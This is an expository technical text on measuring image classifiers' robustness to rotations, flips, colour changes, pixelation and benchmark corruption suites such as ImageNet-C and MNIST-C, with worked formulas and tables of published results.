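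Some subjects, such as satellite images and tissue samples, have no natural orientation, so even a vertical flip barely changes the distribution. Zhang and colleagues train without augmentation on datasets of both kinds, and also on a dataset of animals photographed by fixed cameras, which do have a natural orientation.

Training with random crops overlaps with tests that shift the image in the same way. Engstrom and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images by up to three pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the network recognised it at every position tested. A network trained with random crops scored 66.2%, and one trained without them scored 46.1%. When only one of two networks was trained on a perturbation, comparing their scores on it measures differences in their training recipes more than how they handle unfamiliar images.

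### A fixed panel of alterations

Schreyer and colleagues combined flips with other perturbations in one panel. They altered 8,000 MNIST test images in eight ways:

- a horizontal flip and a vertical flip
- inverted pixel values
- Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.8
- elastic stretching, which warps the image like a rubber sheet, in a low and a high setting

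For CIFAR-10, they added two filters that distort or reduce the colours.

They used the panel to test a detector called SAGE. It is built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the image from them. Theirs also classifies the image. SAGE uses the reconstruction error, the classifier's confidence and the distance to the 100 nearest training images in the compressed space. For each measure, it finds the share of training images with a more extreme value, and the score is the geometric mean of the three shares:

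score = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

A single share near zero makes the whole score low. This helps with blurred CIFAR-10 images. The autoencoder reconstructs them better than ordinary training images, probably because smooth images are easy to reproduce, but they can still be detected with the other two measures.

The average SAGE score was 0.441 for ordinary MNIST test images and 0.075 for altered ones, with inverted and very noisy digits scoring lowest. A separate classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the altered ones. When Schreyer and colleagues rejected every altered image with a SAGE score below 0.05, the F1 score on the altered images rose to 0.90.

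They removed the imposters before this analysis because SAGE can't recognise them. A flipped 5 that looks like a 2 resembles the training images, so a detector is arguably right to accept it. But they apparently kept the illegible flips, so a classifier still had to label a mirrored 4 as "4" to be counted correct.

Horizontally flipped CIFAR-10 images scored about the same as unaltered ones, although Schreyer and colleagues used no augmentation. Their autoencoder started from a network trained on ImageNet, possibly with such flips, which could explain the result. So could the fact that CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles already face both ways. Over the whole CIFAR-10 panel, a separate classifier's average precision was 0.44, and it rose to 0.86 after the detector rejected images scoring below 0.2. These averages are hard to interpret because they pool flipped images with heavily distorted ones,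 and so depend on how many mild alterations the panel contains.

### Random angles and worst angles

A rotation has a strength, so the builder must also decide how to choose the angle. Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the random test, each image gets one angle drawn evenly from −30 to 30 degrees. In the worst-case test, the researcher tries 31 angles over the same range and counts the image as correct only if the network gets every one right. If c(x, θ) is 1 when the network labels image x correctly at angle θ, and 0 otherwise, then

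random accuracy = average over x of [average over θ of c(x, θ)]

worst-case accuracy = average over x of [minimum over θ of c(x, θ)].

They also ran both tests combining rotation with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. Five horizontal positions, five vertical positions and 31 angles give 775 combinations per image. The table shows results for networks with standard training.

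| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst rotation | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Random rotation and movement | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst rotation and movement | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

These results are dated. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than 7% of ordinary test images, while a fine-tuned vision transformer in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments misclassified 1.5%. The gap between the random and worst-case results is still instructive. With the same network and the same range of angles, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.4% when the angles were chosen at random and 24.7% when they were chosen to be the worst case.

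The gap also shows that the errors are concentrated in certain images. If every CIFAR-10 image had an independent 24.6% chance of being misclassified at each angle, almost none would be classified correctly at all 31 angles, but about a quarter were. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that cause errors are scattered, so a network may misclassify an image at a small tilt and classify it correctly at a larger one. Testing only the two ends of the range would therefore miss many errors.

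The random figure estimates accuracy for a camera whose tilt varies evenly over the range. Few cameras tilt that way, and accuracy would be higher for one that is usually held almost level. The worst-case figure matters more when an attacker can choose the angle, or when a single failure on an object has serious consequences.

Worst-case accuracy also depends on how hard the researcher searched. When images were both rotated and shifted, the worst of ten random tries left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 20.1%, but searching the full grid reduced it to 2.8%. A search that followed the gradient of the network's error, the usual way to find adversarial noise, left accuracy at 62.7%, no more damaging than a single random try. The error has many small peaks as the angle and position change, and the gradient search gets stuck on them. Even the full grid can miss a bad angle between two grid points.

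Lost corners do not explain the drops in accuracy. Networks trained on images placed on a black canvas, which keeps the whole picture visible, had a worst-case accuracy of 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when the images were rotated and shifted. Networks trained with one type of filling, either black or a mirrored copy of the image, also did much worse when tested with the other.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet, the same method raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 66.0%. This ImageNet network was more accurate on randomly altered images, at 68.6%. Almost all its training images were tilted and had black corners, so ordinary photographs may have become unusual inputs. Training on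 the worst of ten random alterations worked better, raising ImageNet worst-case accuracy to 52.8% with no loss on unaltered images.

### Rotation invariance and accuracy on other sets

A network is rotation-invariant if turning an image does not change its output. Deng and colleagues asked whether rotation-invariant networks also do better on quite different shifts. They compared 150 ImageNet models on the ordinary validation set and on seven OOD sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and blurred photographs.

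Their measure, effective invariance, needs no labels. If a network gives an image and its turned copy the same label, with confidences p and pₜ, then

EI = √(p × pₜ),

and if the labels differ, EI is 0. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, for instance, two matching labels give 0.6. They averaged this over all images and over turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

Models with higher effective invariance were also more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.915 on the sets in the main comparison and 0.88 on the two hardest, where 83 of the models scored below 20%. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line. They first transformed accuracy to log(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.)

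The confidence term is important. Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks had far more rotation-invariant final outputs than trained ones, probably because an untrained network hardly responds to its input. With 1,000 classes, an untrained network would give each label a probability of about 0.001, so its effective invariance would be close to zero. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. It tracked accuracy well on the ordinary validation set but poorly on harder sets, where a network often spreads its probability over many classes, making the two lists look alike.

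The correlation does not show that rotation invariance causes robustness. It also appears on the ordinary validation set, so invariance and robustness may both be signs of a good network. Deng and colleagues do not report how much invariance helps predict robustness once ordinary accuracy is known. ImageNet contains very few upside-down dogs or vehicles, as Kvinge and colleagues point out, so a network can do well on it without recognising them. Models trained on much larger collections tended to be both more invariant and more accurate. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation departed from the trend on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

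Deng and colleagues also tested individual models on many perturbed copies of ImageNet, and found a correlation above 0.93 between a model's invariance and its accuracy on each set. An engineer could use this to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images, as they could with the group's earlier rotation-prediction method. But the estimate assumes that rotating an image does not change its label. On handwritten digits, a network that correctly read an upside-down 6 as a 9 would get an effective invariance of zero for that image.

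## Colour jitter and pixelation: turning an augmentation into a measured test

Changing an image's colour or resolution seldom makes one object look like another, so these changes mostly avoid the label problems of flips and rotations, although a shift in hue can make a lemon look like a lime. Setting the strength of the change is harder. Colour jitter, which developers use for data augmentation, changes an image's colours at random, but a test needs changes of known size that other researchers can repeat. As in tests that use flips, the classifier must also not have been trained on the same change.

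### Four colour operations on one pixel

Take an orange-brown pixel whose red, green and blue values are x = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), on a scale from 0 to 1. To find its grey value y, PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, weights the three channels unequally:

y = 0.2989 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

This gives 0.497. If m is the average grey value of the whole image, the operations in PyTorch's image library, torchvision, are:

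- Brightness: x′ = b × x
- Contrast: x′ = c × x + (1 − c) × m
- Saturation: x′ = s × x + (1 − s) × y
- Hue: convert the pixel to HSV, add h to its hue, and convert it back.

HSV describes a colour by its hue (a position on the colour wheel), saturation, and value, which is the largest of the red, green and blue channels. The hue shift h is a fraction of a full turn. Setting b, c or s to 1, or h to 0, changes nothing. The software clips results to the range 0 to 1.

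| Operation | Setting | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | b = 1.5 | (1, 0.6, 0.3) |
| Contrast, in an image with m = 0.4 | c = 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) |
| Saturation | s = 0.5 | (0.65, 0.45, 0.35) |
| Hue | h = 1/3 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) |

These operations can change more than the property they are named after. Clipping the brighter pixel's red value from 1.2 to 1 changes the proportions of the channels and moves the hue from 20 to about 26 degrees, so a brightness test also changes the colours of bright areas. The hue shift turns the pixel green and raises its grey value from 0.50 to 0.58.

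### Random factors and fixed factors

According to PyTorch's documentation, *ColorJitter* with a brightness setting of B draws the brightness factor uniformly between max(0, 1 − B) and 1 + B. Contrast and saturation work the same way. The hue shift lies between −H and H, where H is at most 0.5, or half a turn around the colour wheel.

All these ranges include a factor of 1, which leaves the image unchanged. With B = 0.5, a fifth of the images get a factor within 0.1 of 1 and look almost like the originals. Suppose a classifier scores 95% when the factor is between 0.75 and 1.25, and 55% outside that range. Half of the draws fall in each group, so its average is 75%, the same as that of a classifier that scores 75% at every factor. When B is above 1, the range is also no longer centred on 1. With B = 2, factors run from 0 to 3, so the test brightens images on average.

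When several operations are switched on, the function also applies them in random order. Raising the example pixel's brightness by 1.5 and then halving its saturation gives (0.84, 0.64, 0.49). The reverse order gives (0.97, 0.67, 0.52), because the red channel then stays below the limit.

Colour jitter can serve as a measured test if its factors are fixed. The function accepts a minimum and a maximum instead of a single setting, so setting both to 1.5 for brightness always multiplies brightness by 1.5. A builder can make one test set for each of several factors, with only one operation switched on, and plot accuracy against the factor. The colour change has to come before normalisation because the hue conversion does not work on negative pixel values.

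A builder who wants random variation can fix the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. But if the images load in a different order, the factors go to different images. It is safer to draw a factor for each image once and record it. An answer in the forum thread *Pytorch color jitter* explains how to reuse one draw on several images.

The same factors can produce different images in different software. According to the documentation page *icevision_ColorJitter*, Albumentations, another image library, gives slightly different results from torchvision because the two use different HSV formulas and handle out-of-range values differently.

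Storing the finished images avoids all these problems. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of perturbed ImageNet photographs. In their instructions, available in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer testing on the stored JPEG files to computing the perturbations afresh, so that everyone uses the same images. They also released stored files for CIFAR-10-C. However, users can test only the perturbation strengths that the builder stored, and JPEG compression slightly alters the images.

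### The same names for different operations

The code for these benchmarks defines colour changes differently from torchvision. In the adapted copy included in the software package YAMLE, "brightness" adds a constant to the HSV value, whereas torchvision multiplies all three channels by a factor. At ImageNet-C's highest severity level the constant is 0.5, which turns a black pixel mid-grey; multiplication would leave it black. The benchmarks also only reduce contrast, while torchvision can raise it too.

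A severity number can mean very little, as the saturation corruption shows. The code multiplies the HSV saturation by one constant and adds another. The table shows the result of applying CIFAR-10-C's settings to the example pixel, whose saturation is 0.75.

| Severity | Change in saturation | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.3 | (0.8, 0.68, 0.62) |
| 2 | × 0.1 | (0.8, 0.76, 0.74) |
| 3 | × 1.5 | (0.8, 0.27, 0) |
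| 4 | × 2, then + 0.1 | (0.8, 0.27, 0) |
| 5 | × 2.5, then + 0.2 | (0.8, 0.27, 0) |

The first two severity levels remove most of the colour and the other three exaggerate it. Saturation can't exceed 1, so a pixel that reaches this limit at level 3 is identical at levels 4 and 5. Grey pixels change at levels 4 and 5. They have no hue, but the software assigns them hue 0, which is red, so the added saturation turns them slightly pink. A graph of accuracy against severity for this perturbation would therefore mix at least two effects.

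### Greyscale and recoloured sets

A greyscale test set uses a saturation factor of 0 and copies the grey value into all three channels. Shapes and most textures remain, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the classifier relied on colour. But the set is a poor test of detection because its three channels are identical, like those of MNIST digits stored in a colour format.

In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 images with 19 perturbations at five severity levels. The detector reached an AUROC of 100% on the saturation changes at every level. If they used the released settings, this includes two sets of nearly grey images. The result doesn't show whether a classifier could still classify the objects correctly.

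Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, recoloured CIFAR-10 by adding 30 to the red value of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, up to three times. The setting is easy to reproduce, but equal steps may not have equal effects. For example, a red value of 204 rises to 234 after one step. If the software clips at 255, the second step adds only 21 and the third adds nothing, while pixels with low red values keep changing.

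They built the red images to compare ways of updating a classifier as its pictures change over time. Across their sequences of shifts, training on all the earlier images and then fine-tuning on the latest ones tended to work well. Methods that used the order of the changes did not improve results. Since these methods train on tinted images, their accuracy does not measure how a classifier copes with an unfamiliar tint. To measure that, a researcher would have to train only on the original colours and test on each tint separately.

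### What pixelation removes

Pixelation shrinks an image and then enlarges it back to its original size. Shrinking averages the pixels in each cell of a coarser grid, and enlarging copies each average back over its cell. With a scale factor of 0.25, a 224 × 224 image shrinks to 56 × 56. After enlarging, each 4 × 4 block of pixels has a single colour, and the number of independent values per channel has fallen from 50,176 to 3,136.

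The same factor reduces a 32-pixel image to 8 × 8 cells, or 64 values per channel. A dog that fills half the image's width would span 28 cells in the large image and four in the small one. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore chose milder factors for CIFAR-10-C than for ImageNet-C. The table lists both sets of factors and the number of cells along each side, which the code rounds down.

| Severity | ImageNet-C factor | Cells per side (of 224) | CIFAR-10-C factor | Cells per side (of 32) | CIFAR-10 pixels left unaltered (%) |
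|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 134 | 0.95 | 30 | 77 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 112 | 0.9 | 28 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 89 | 0.85 | 27 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67 | 0.75 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56 | 0.65 | 20 | 6 |

At its strongest pixelation level, CIFAR-10-C scales images by a factor of 0.65, which is milder than the 0.6 that ImageNet-C uses at its weakest. Yet even at the strongest level, an ImageNet-C image has far more cells than an original CIFAR-10 image has pixels. Severity levels are therefore not comparable between the two benchmarks, whether measured by the detail lost or the detail left.

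The values in the last column follow from the grid size. At severity 1, each row has 30 cells to cover 32 pixels, so 28 cells cover one pixel each and two cover a pair. A pixel changes only if its row or column belongs to a pair, so 784 (28 × 28) of the 1,024 pixels keep their exact values and the image hardly looks pixelated.

### How the classifier's own resizing interferes

Many classifiers resize their input, which can completely remove the effect of pixelation. Suppose a network takes 56 × 56 pixels and shrinks 224-pixel images by averaging each 4 × 4 block. An image pixelated to 56 cells per side has one colour per block, so it shrinks to the same picture as the original and accuracy can't fall. If the software instead shrinks by copying single pixels, the pixelated image may even produce a better picture than the original, because pixelation has averaged away the fine texture that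 causes aliasing.

Resizing can also degrade a pixelated image further when the grids don't line up. At severity 4, ImageNet-C's pixelated images have 67 cells per side. If one were resized for a network with a 64-pixel input, most of the new pixels would mix neighbouring cells, and the result would be blurrier than the original photograph resized directly to 64 pixels.

The order of the steps matters most with small images. Developers often enlarge CIFAR-10 images to suit a network with 224-pixel inputs. Pixelating with a factor of 0.25 before the enlargement leaves 8 × 8 cells, while pixelating afterwards leaves 56 × 56, which is more than the 32 × 32 pixels of the original, so little detail disappears. The examples in a tutorial for Torch-Uncertainty, a PyTorch library, perturb CIFAR-10 images at 32 pixels and then enlarge them to 256, but resize larger photographs to 256 before perturbing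 them. Either order can be right, as long as the settings suit the size of the image being perturbed. If a pixelated image is then enlarged with smooth interpolation, the edges of the blocks soften, and the network receives something closer to a blurred image than a pixelated one.

### Uneven steps in a detector's results

Such settings affected the published results for InFlow, Kumar and colleagues' detector. On pixelated CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC at the five severity levels, from mildest to strongest, was 50.0%, 52.5%, 55.0%, 54.7% and 72.9%, compared with 52.9% on unaltered test images. InFlow therefore failed to detect the two mildest levels, barely detected the next two, and clearly detected only the strongest, so the average of 57.0% is a poor summary of its performance.

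The uneven spacing of the levels may be part of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues don't state their scale factors, but they followed Hendrycks and Dietterich's design. With the released settings, moving from severity 2 to 3 removes one cell per side, moving from 3 to 4 removes three, and moving from 4 to 5 removes four. Spacing can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC did not rise from severity 3 to 4 despite the loss of three cells.

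The detector's design probably accounts for some of the rest. Like Glow, InFlow computes an image's likelihood through a learned, reversible conversion. Kumar and colleagues added a switch that considers 50 test images at a time:

1. An encoder reduces each image to 32 numbers.
2. A statistical test compares the 50 test images with 250 training images, using a measure of the difference between the two groups.
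3. It shuffles the two groups together 100 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ more than the real ones.
4. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the switch turns off the model's learned conversion for all 50 images, which lowers their likelihood.

If flagged images always score below the training images, and the others score about the same as them, the AUROC is roughly 50% plus half the share of flagged batches. A false-alarm rate of 5% would give an AUROC of 52.5%, close to the figure for unaltered images. By the same estimate, the detector would have flagged about 46% of batches at the highest pixelation level. Because it either flags a batch or doesn't, the detector can fail to react to several small increases in strength and then react strongly to the next.

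The switch also helps to explain the opposite result for colour. InFlow scored 100% at every level of brightness, contrast and saturation change. CIFAR-10-C's mildest brightness change adds only 0.05 to the HSV value, and many ordinary photographs are brighter than average by more than that. But the average brightness of a batch of 50 photographs varies about seven times less than the brightness of a single one, so a small shift shared by the whole batch is easier to detect. A camera system that tests one picture at a time would not have this advantage.

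## Fixed suites of perturbations: MNIST-C, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Researchers who choose the perturbations and strengths for a test can, even unintentionally, pick ones on which a favoured method does well. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C partly to prevent this. Everyone who uses it tests on the same perturbations at the same strengths and reports the same summary score. CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C apply the idea to smaller images.

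### How ImageNet-C is built

ImageNet-C applies 15 perturbations to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, each at five severity levels. This gives 75 altered copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete particles; and impulse noise, the scattered wrong pixels that bit errors can cause.
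- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, and the zoom blur of a camera moving quickly towards an object.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Several perturbations also vary at random within a level, so each foggy photograph gets a different fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C applies the same perturbations to CIFAR-10's test images, with different settings.

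Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test perturbations and ask anyone who does so to report it. Developers may train on any other data and use ordinary augmentation, including distortions such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra perturbations for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (mud or rain on the lens) and saturation.

### Two scores that can disagree

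Some perturbations are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let E_c be a classifier's error rate under perturbation c, averaged over the five severity levels, and A_c the same average for AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE_c = E_c / A_c,

usually given in per cent. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. (The average over severity levels can hide where a classifier starts to fail.)

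A classifier can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, altered or not. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the perturbation adds:

relative CE_c = (E_c − E_clean) / (A_c − A_clean).

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 perturbations. The next table shows how to calculate both scores for JPEG compression on two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training. The two networks' JPEG errors come from multiplying their published CEs by AlexNet's error.

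| | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images (%) | 43.5 | 25.8 | 30.2 |
| Error on JPEG-compressed images (%) | 60.7 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Increase (points) | 17.2 | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| CE | 100 | 83 | 85 |
| Relative CE | 100 | 143 | 124 |

The published relative CEs are 144 and 126, and the small differences come from rounding. VGG-19 makes fewer errors on the compressed images but loses more accuracy to the compression. The ranking also depends on the measure when the scores are averaged over all 15 perturbations. VGG-19 has the better mCE, 81.6 against 84.7, and ResNet-18 has the better relative mCE, 103.9 against 111.1.

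Someone choosing a classifier for blurry photographs cares about total errors, which the mCE reflects. The relative mCE is closer to a measure of robustness, but classifiers with little accuracy to lose can score well on it. A classifier that labelled every image "goldfish" would be wrong on 99.9% of ImageNet's images with or without a perturbation. Its relative mCE would be a perfect 0, while its mCE would be about 129.

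ResNet-50, a common reference model, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Multiplying its CEs by AlexNet's error rates gives an average error of about 61% on the corrupted images, lower than the 76.7% that the mCE might suggest.

ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, although its clean error is 20 points lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that mCE had improved mostly because ordinary accuracy had. Elastic stretching and JPEG compression strongly influence ResNet-50's score because they raise AlexNet's error relatively little, so small differences in other models' increases produce large ratios. Without these two perturbations, its relative mCE would be 99.8, still no real improvement on AlexNet.

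The finding did not hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, reached a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4), so ImageNet-C can rank models differently than accuracy on clean images does.

A broad suite can also reveal fixes that help with one problem but cause another. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from the images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

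### ImageNet-P and changed predictions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second set, ImageNet-P, to test whether a classifier's predictions stay stable under very small changes. They used ten perturbations to turn each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in another it gradually brightens.

The main measure is the flip probability, in which a "flip" is a changed prediction and has nothing to do with mirrored images:

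flip probability = changes of label between neighbouring frames / pairs of neighbouring frames.

If a network labels five frames "cat, cat, dog, cat, cat", the label changes in two of the four consecutive pairs, so the flip probability is 50%. In noise sequences, each noisy frame contains fresh noise and is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame, so the same five labels would give 25%. The mean flip rate is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations.

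ResNet-18 changed its label in 15.6% of neighbouring pairs when the image changed slightly in scale. A model can also be more stable than another under perturbation but less accurate. VGG-19 without batch normalisation has a better mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

The flip probability does not depend on whether the labels are correct. A network that switches from "cat" to "dog" after ten frames and stays wrong for the next twenty has flipped only once, and a program that always answers "goldfish" never flips.

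### MNIST-C: choosing 15 perturbations from 31

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, made a similar suite for handwritten digits. They began with 31 perturbations and selected 15 by four principles:

- Non-triviality: the perturbation must lower the accuracy of modern networks.
- Semantic invariance: a person must still read the same digit, which they checked by looking at the images.
- Realism: the change could plausibly occur, through the camera, the surroundings or marks on the paper.
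- Breadth: the perturbations should cover many kinds of failure and avoid duplicates, both in appearance and in their effect on networks.

Unlike ImageNet-C, MNIST-C uses one severity level for each perturbation. Seven of its 15 perturbations are adapted from ImageNet-C. The others include shifting the digit, drawing a zigzag over it, inverting a vertical stripe, and replacing the digit with its outline using the Canny edge detector.

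A simple convolutional network scored 99.22% on ordinary MNIST digits and averaged 90.68% across the 15 MNIST-C perturbations. The published MNIST-C mean is 91.21% because it includes the score on the unaltered digits. The average depends heavily on two perturbations, shifted digits (56.3% accuracy) and Canny edges (67.2%), which account for 55% of the errors on the perturbed digits. The network is fairly accurate on most of the others.

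Mu and Gilmer also measured how much a network gains from training on the perturbations. They took the network trained on clean digits and trained it further on altered ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean digits only | The other 30 perturbations | All 31 | Only the one tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digits | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
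| Changed scale | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Mean of the 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 | 99.1 |

Training on a perturbation nearly eliminates the errors it causes. Training on the other 30 instead raises mean accuracy by only 1.5 points, and all of that gain comes from shifted digits. Accuracy on the remaining 14 perturbations falls by 0.6 points on average, and on inverted stripes it falls by 16 points. A high score on a perturbation used in training is therefore poor evidence that the network can handle a new one.

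Mu and Gilmer also tested networks trained to resist adversarial noise, the small pixel changes that an attacker chooses to cause errors. All of them did worse on MNIST-C than the ordinary network. One had learned to treat pixels as either black or white, with a threshold near mid-grey, which removes small changes but fails when the whole image becomes brighter. It recognised 44.6% of brightened digits, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network.

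Another defended network recognised only 10.4% of them, about the level of guessing. Its published relative mCE is 579, calculated with the ordinary network as the reference instead of AlexNet. More than half of that comes from brightness, which lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 1.9 points and the defended one's by 88.1, a ratio of 46. Dividing by a reference model's losses can therefore give very large weight to a perturbation that hardly affects the reference model.

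### Training augmentations that resemble the test

Developers can follow the rule against training on the test perturbations and still train on something very similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated this with motion blur on CIFAR-10 in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained some networks on images made by overlaying shifted or otherwise moved copies of a photograph. Without training on motion blur, these networks recognised motion-blurred images much better than a network with standard training, because overlaid shifted copies look like blur. Training on colour changes gave no such benefit.

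To measure the resemblance, they took a network with standard training and used h(x), the values in its last hidden layer, to describe an image x. They described a transformation t by the average change it causes in these values over 100 images:

f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

For each training scheme, they drew 100,000 random alterations and found the one closest to the test perturbation. They called its distance the minimal sample distance:

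MSD = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − f̄_c‖,

where a runs over the sampled alterations and f̄_c is the average of f over random versions of the test perturbation.

They measured the distance from the test perturbation to the closest training alteration because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. In one experiment, they trained on a mix of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. The distance from the test perturbation to the average training alteration grew steadily as the share of these images fell, so it was a poor guide to the error.

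Mintun and colleagues then compared 512 training schemes, one for each combination of nine simple image operations. The rank correlation between the minimal sample distance and the test error was above 0.6 for 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 perturbations, but not for brightness and two others.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar perturbations. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new perturbations and built ImageNet-C̄ from the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C's. They chose settings that made the new suite about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with standard training. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50.

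| Training augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each training image, while AugMix blends several altered copies of the image. Their improvements on ImageNet-C are nearly equal, at 8.8 points for Patch Gaussian and 8.9 for AugMix. On the new suite, the improvements fall to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian and 5.3 for AugMix. Patch Gaussian's apparent robustness was mostly to noise and similar perturbations.

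To check whether the new perturbations were simply harder for any improved network, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as larger training sets or different designs. They found no consistent decline, which supports their explanation.

The new suite is still only one of many possible selections of perturbations. If two of its ten perturbations were removed, the augmentation methods Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would do hardly better than standard training. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting perturbations like ordinary data, with one group for developing a method and a dissimilar group for the final test. They consider the four tuning perturbations supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

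### Perturbations that measure the same thing

The mCE gives each perturbation equal weight. If three of them test almost the same ability, that ability counts three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to find such duplicates. They define a network's robustness to a perturbation as

R = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on clean images.

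They then train three copies of a network: a standard one, one with perturbation 1 added to its training images, and one with perturbation 2 added. The overlapping score is high if training on either perturbation also helps with the other:

O = max{0, ½ × (gain on 2 from training on 1 / gain on 2 from training on 2 + gain on 1 from training on 2 / gain on 1 from training on 1)}.

Each gain is the increase in R over the standard network. As a hypothetical example, suppose training on motion blur raises R by 0.4 for motion blur and 0.2 for defocus blur, while training on defocus blur raises R by 0.5 for defocus blur and 0.2 for motion blur. The score is ½ × (0.2/0.5 + 0.2/0.4) = 0.45. It is 1 when the two perturbations are identical and 0 when training on neither one raises R for the other.

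Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's perturbations, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Perturbations that damage texture, including blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, also overlapped strongly. Two network designs gave very similar results.

They then divided the suite into the eight perturbations with the most overlap (the three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also found two perturbations that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One covers the border of the image with a uniform shade, and the other covers a random square. The table shows corruption errors for ResNet-50 trained in different ways.

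| Training | Eight with most overlap | Other seven | Border | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT trains a network on noise that a second program adjusts to cause errors, and DeepAugment uses another network to distort training images. Both improve results on the first group by more than 20 points and on the second group by much less, and both do worse than standard training when part of the image is covered. A good mCE therefore does not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside the suite.

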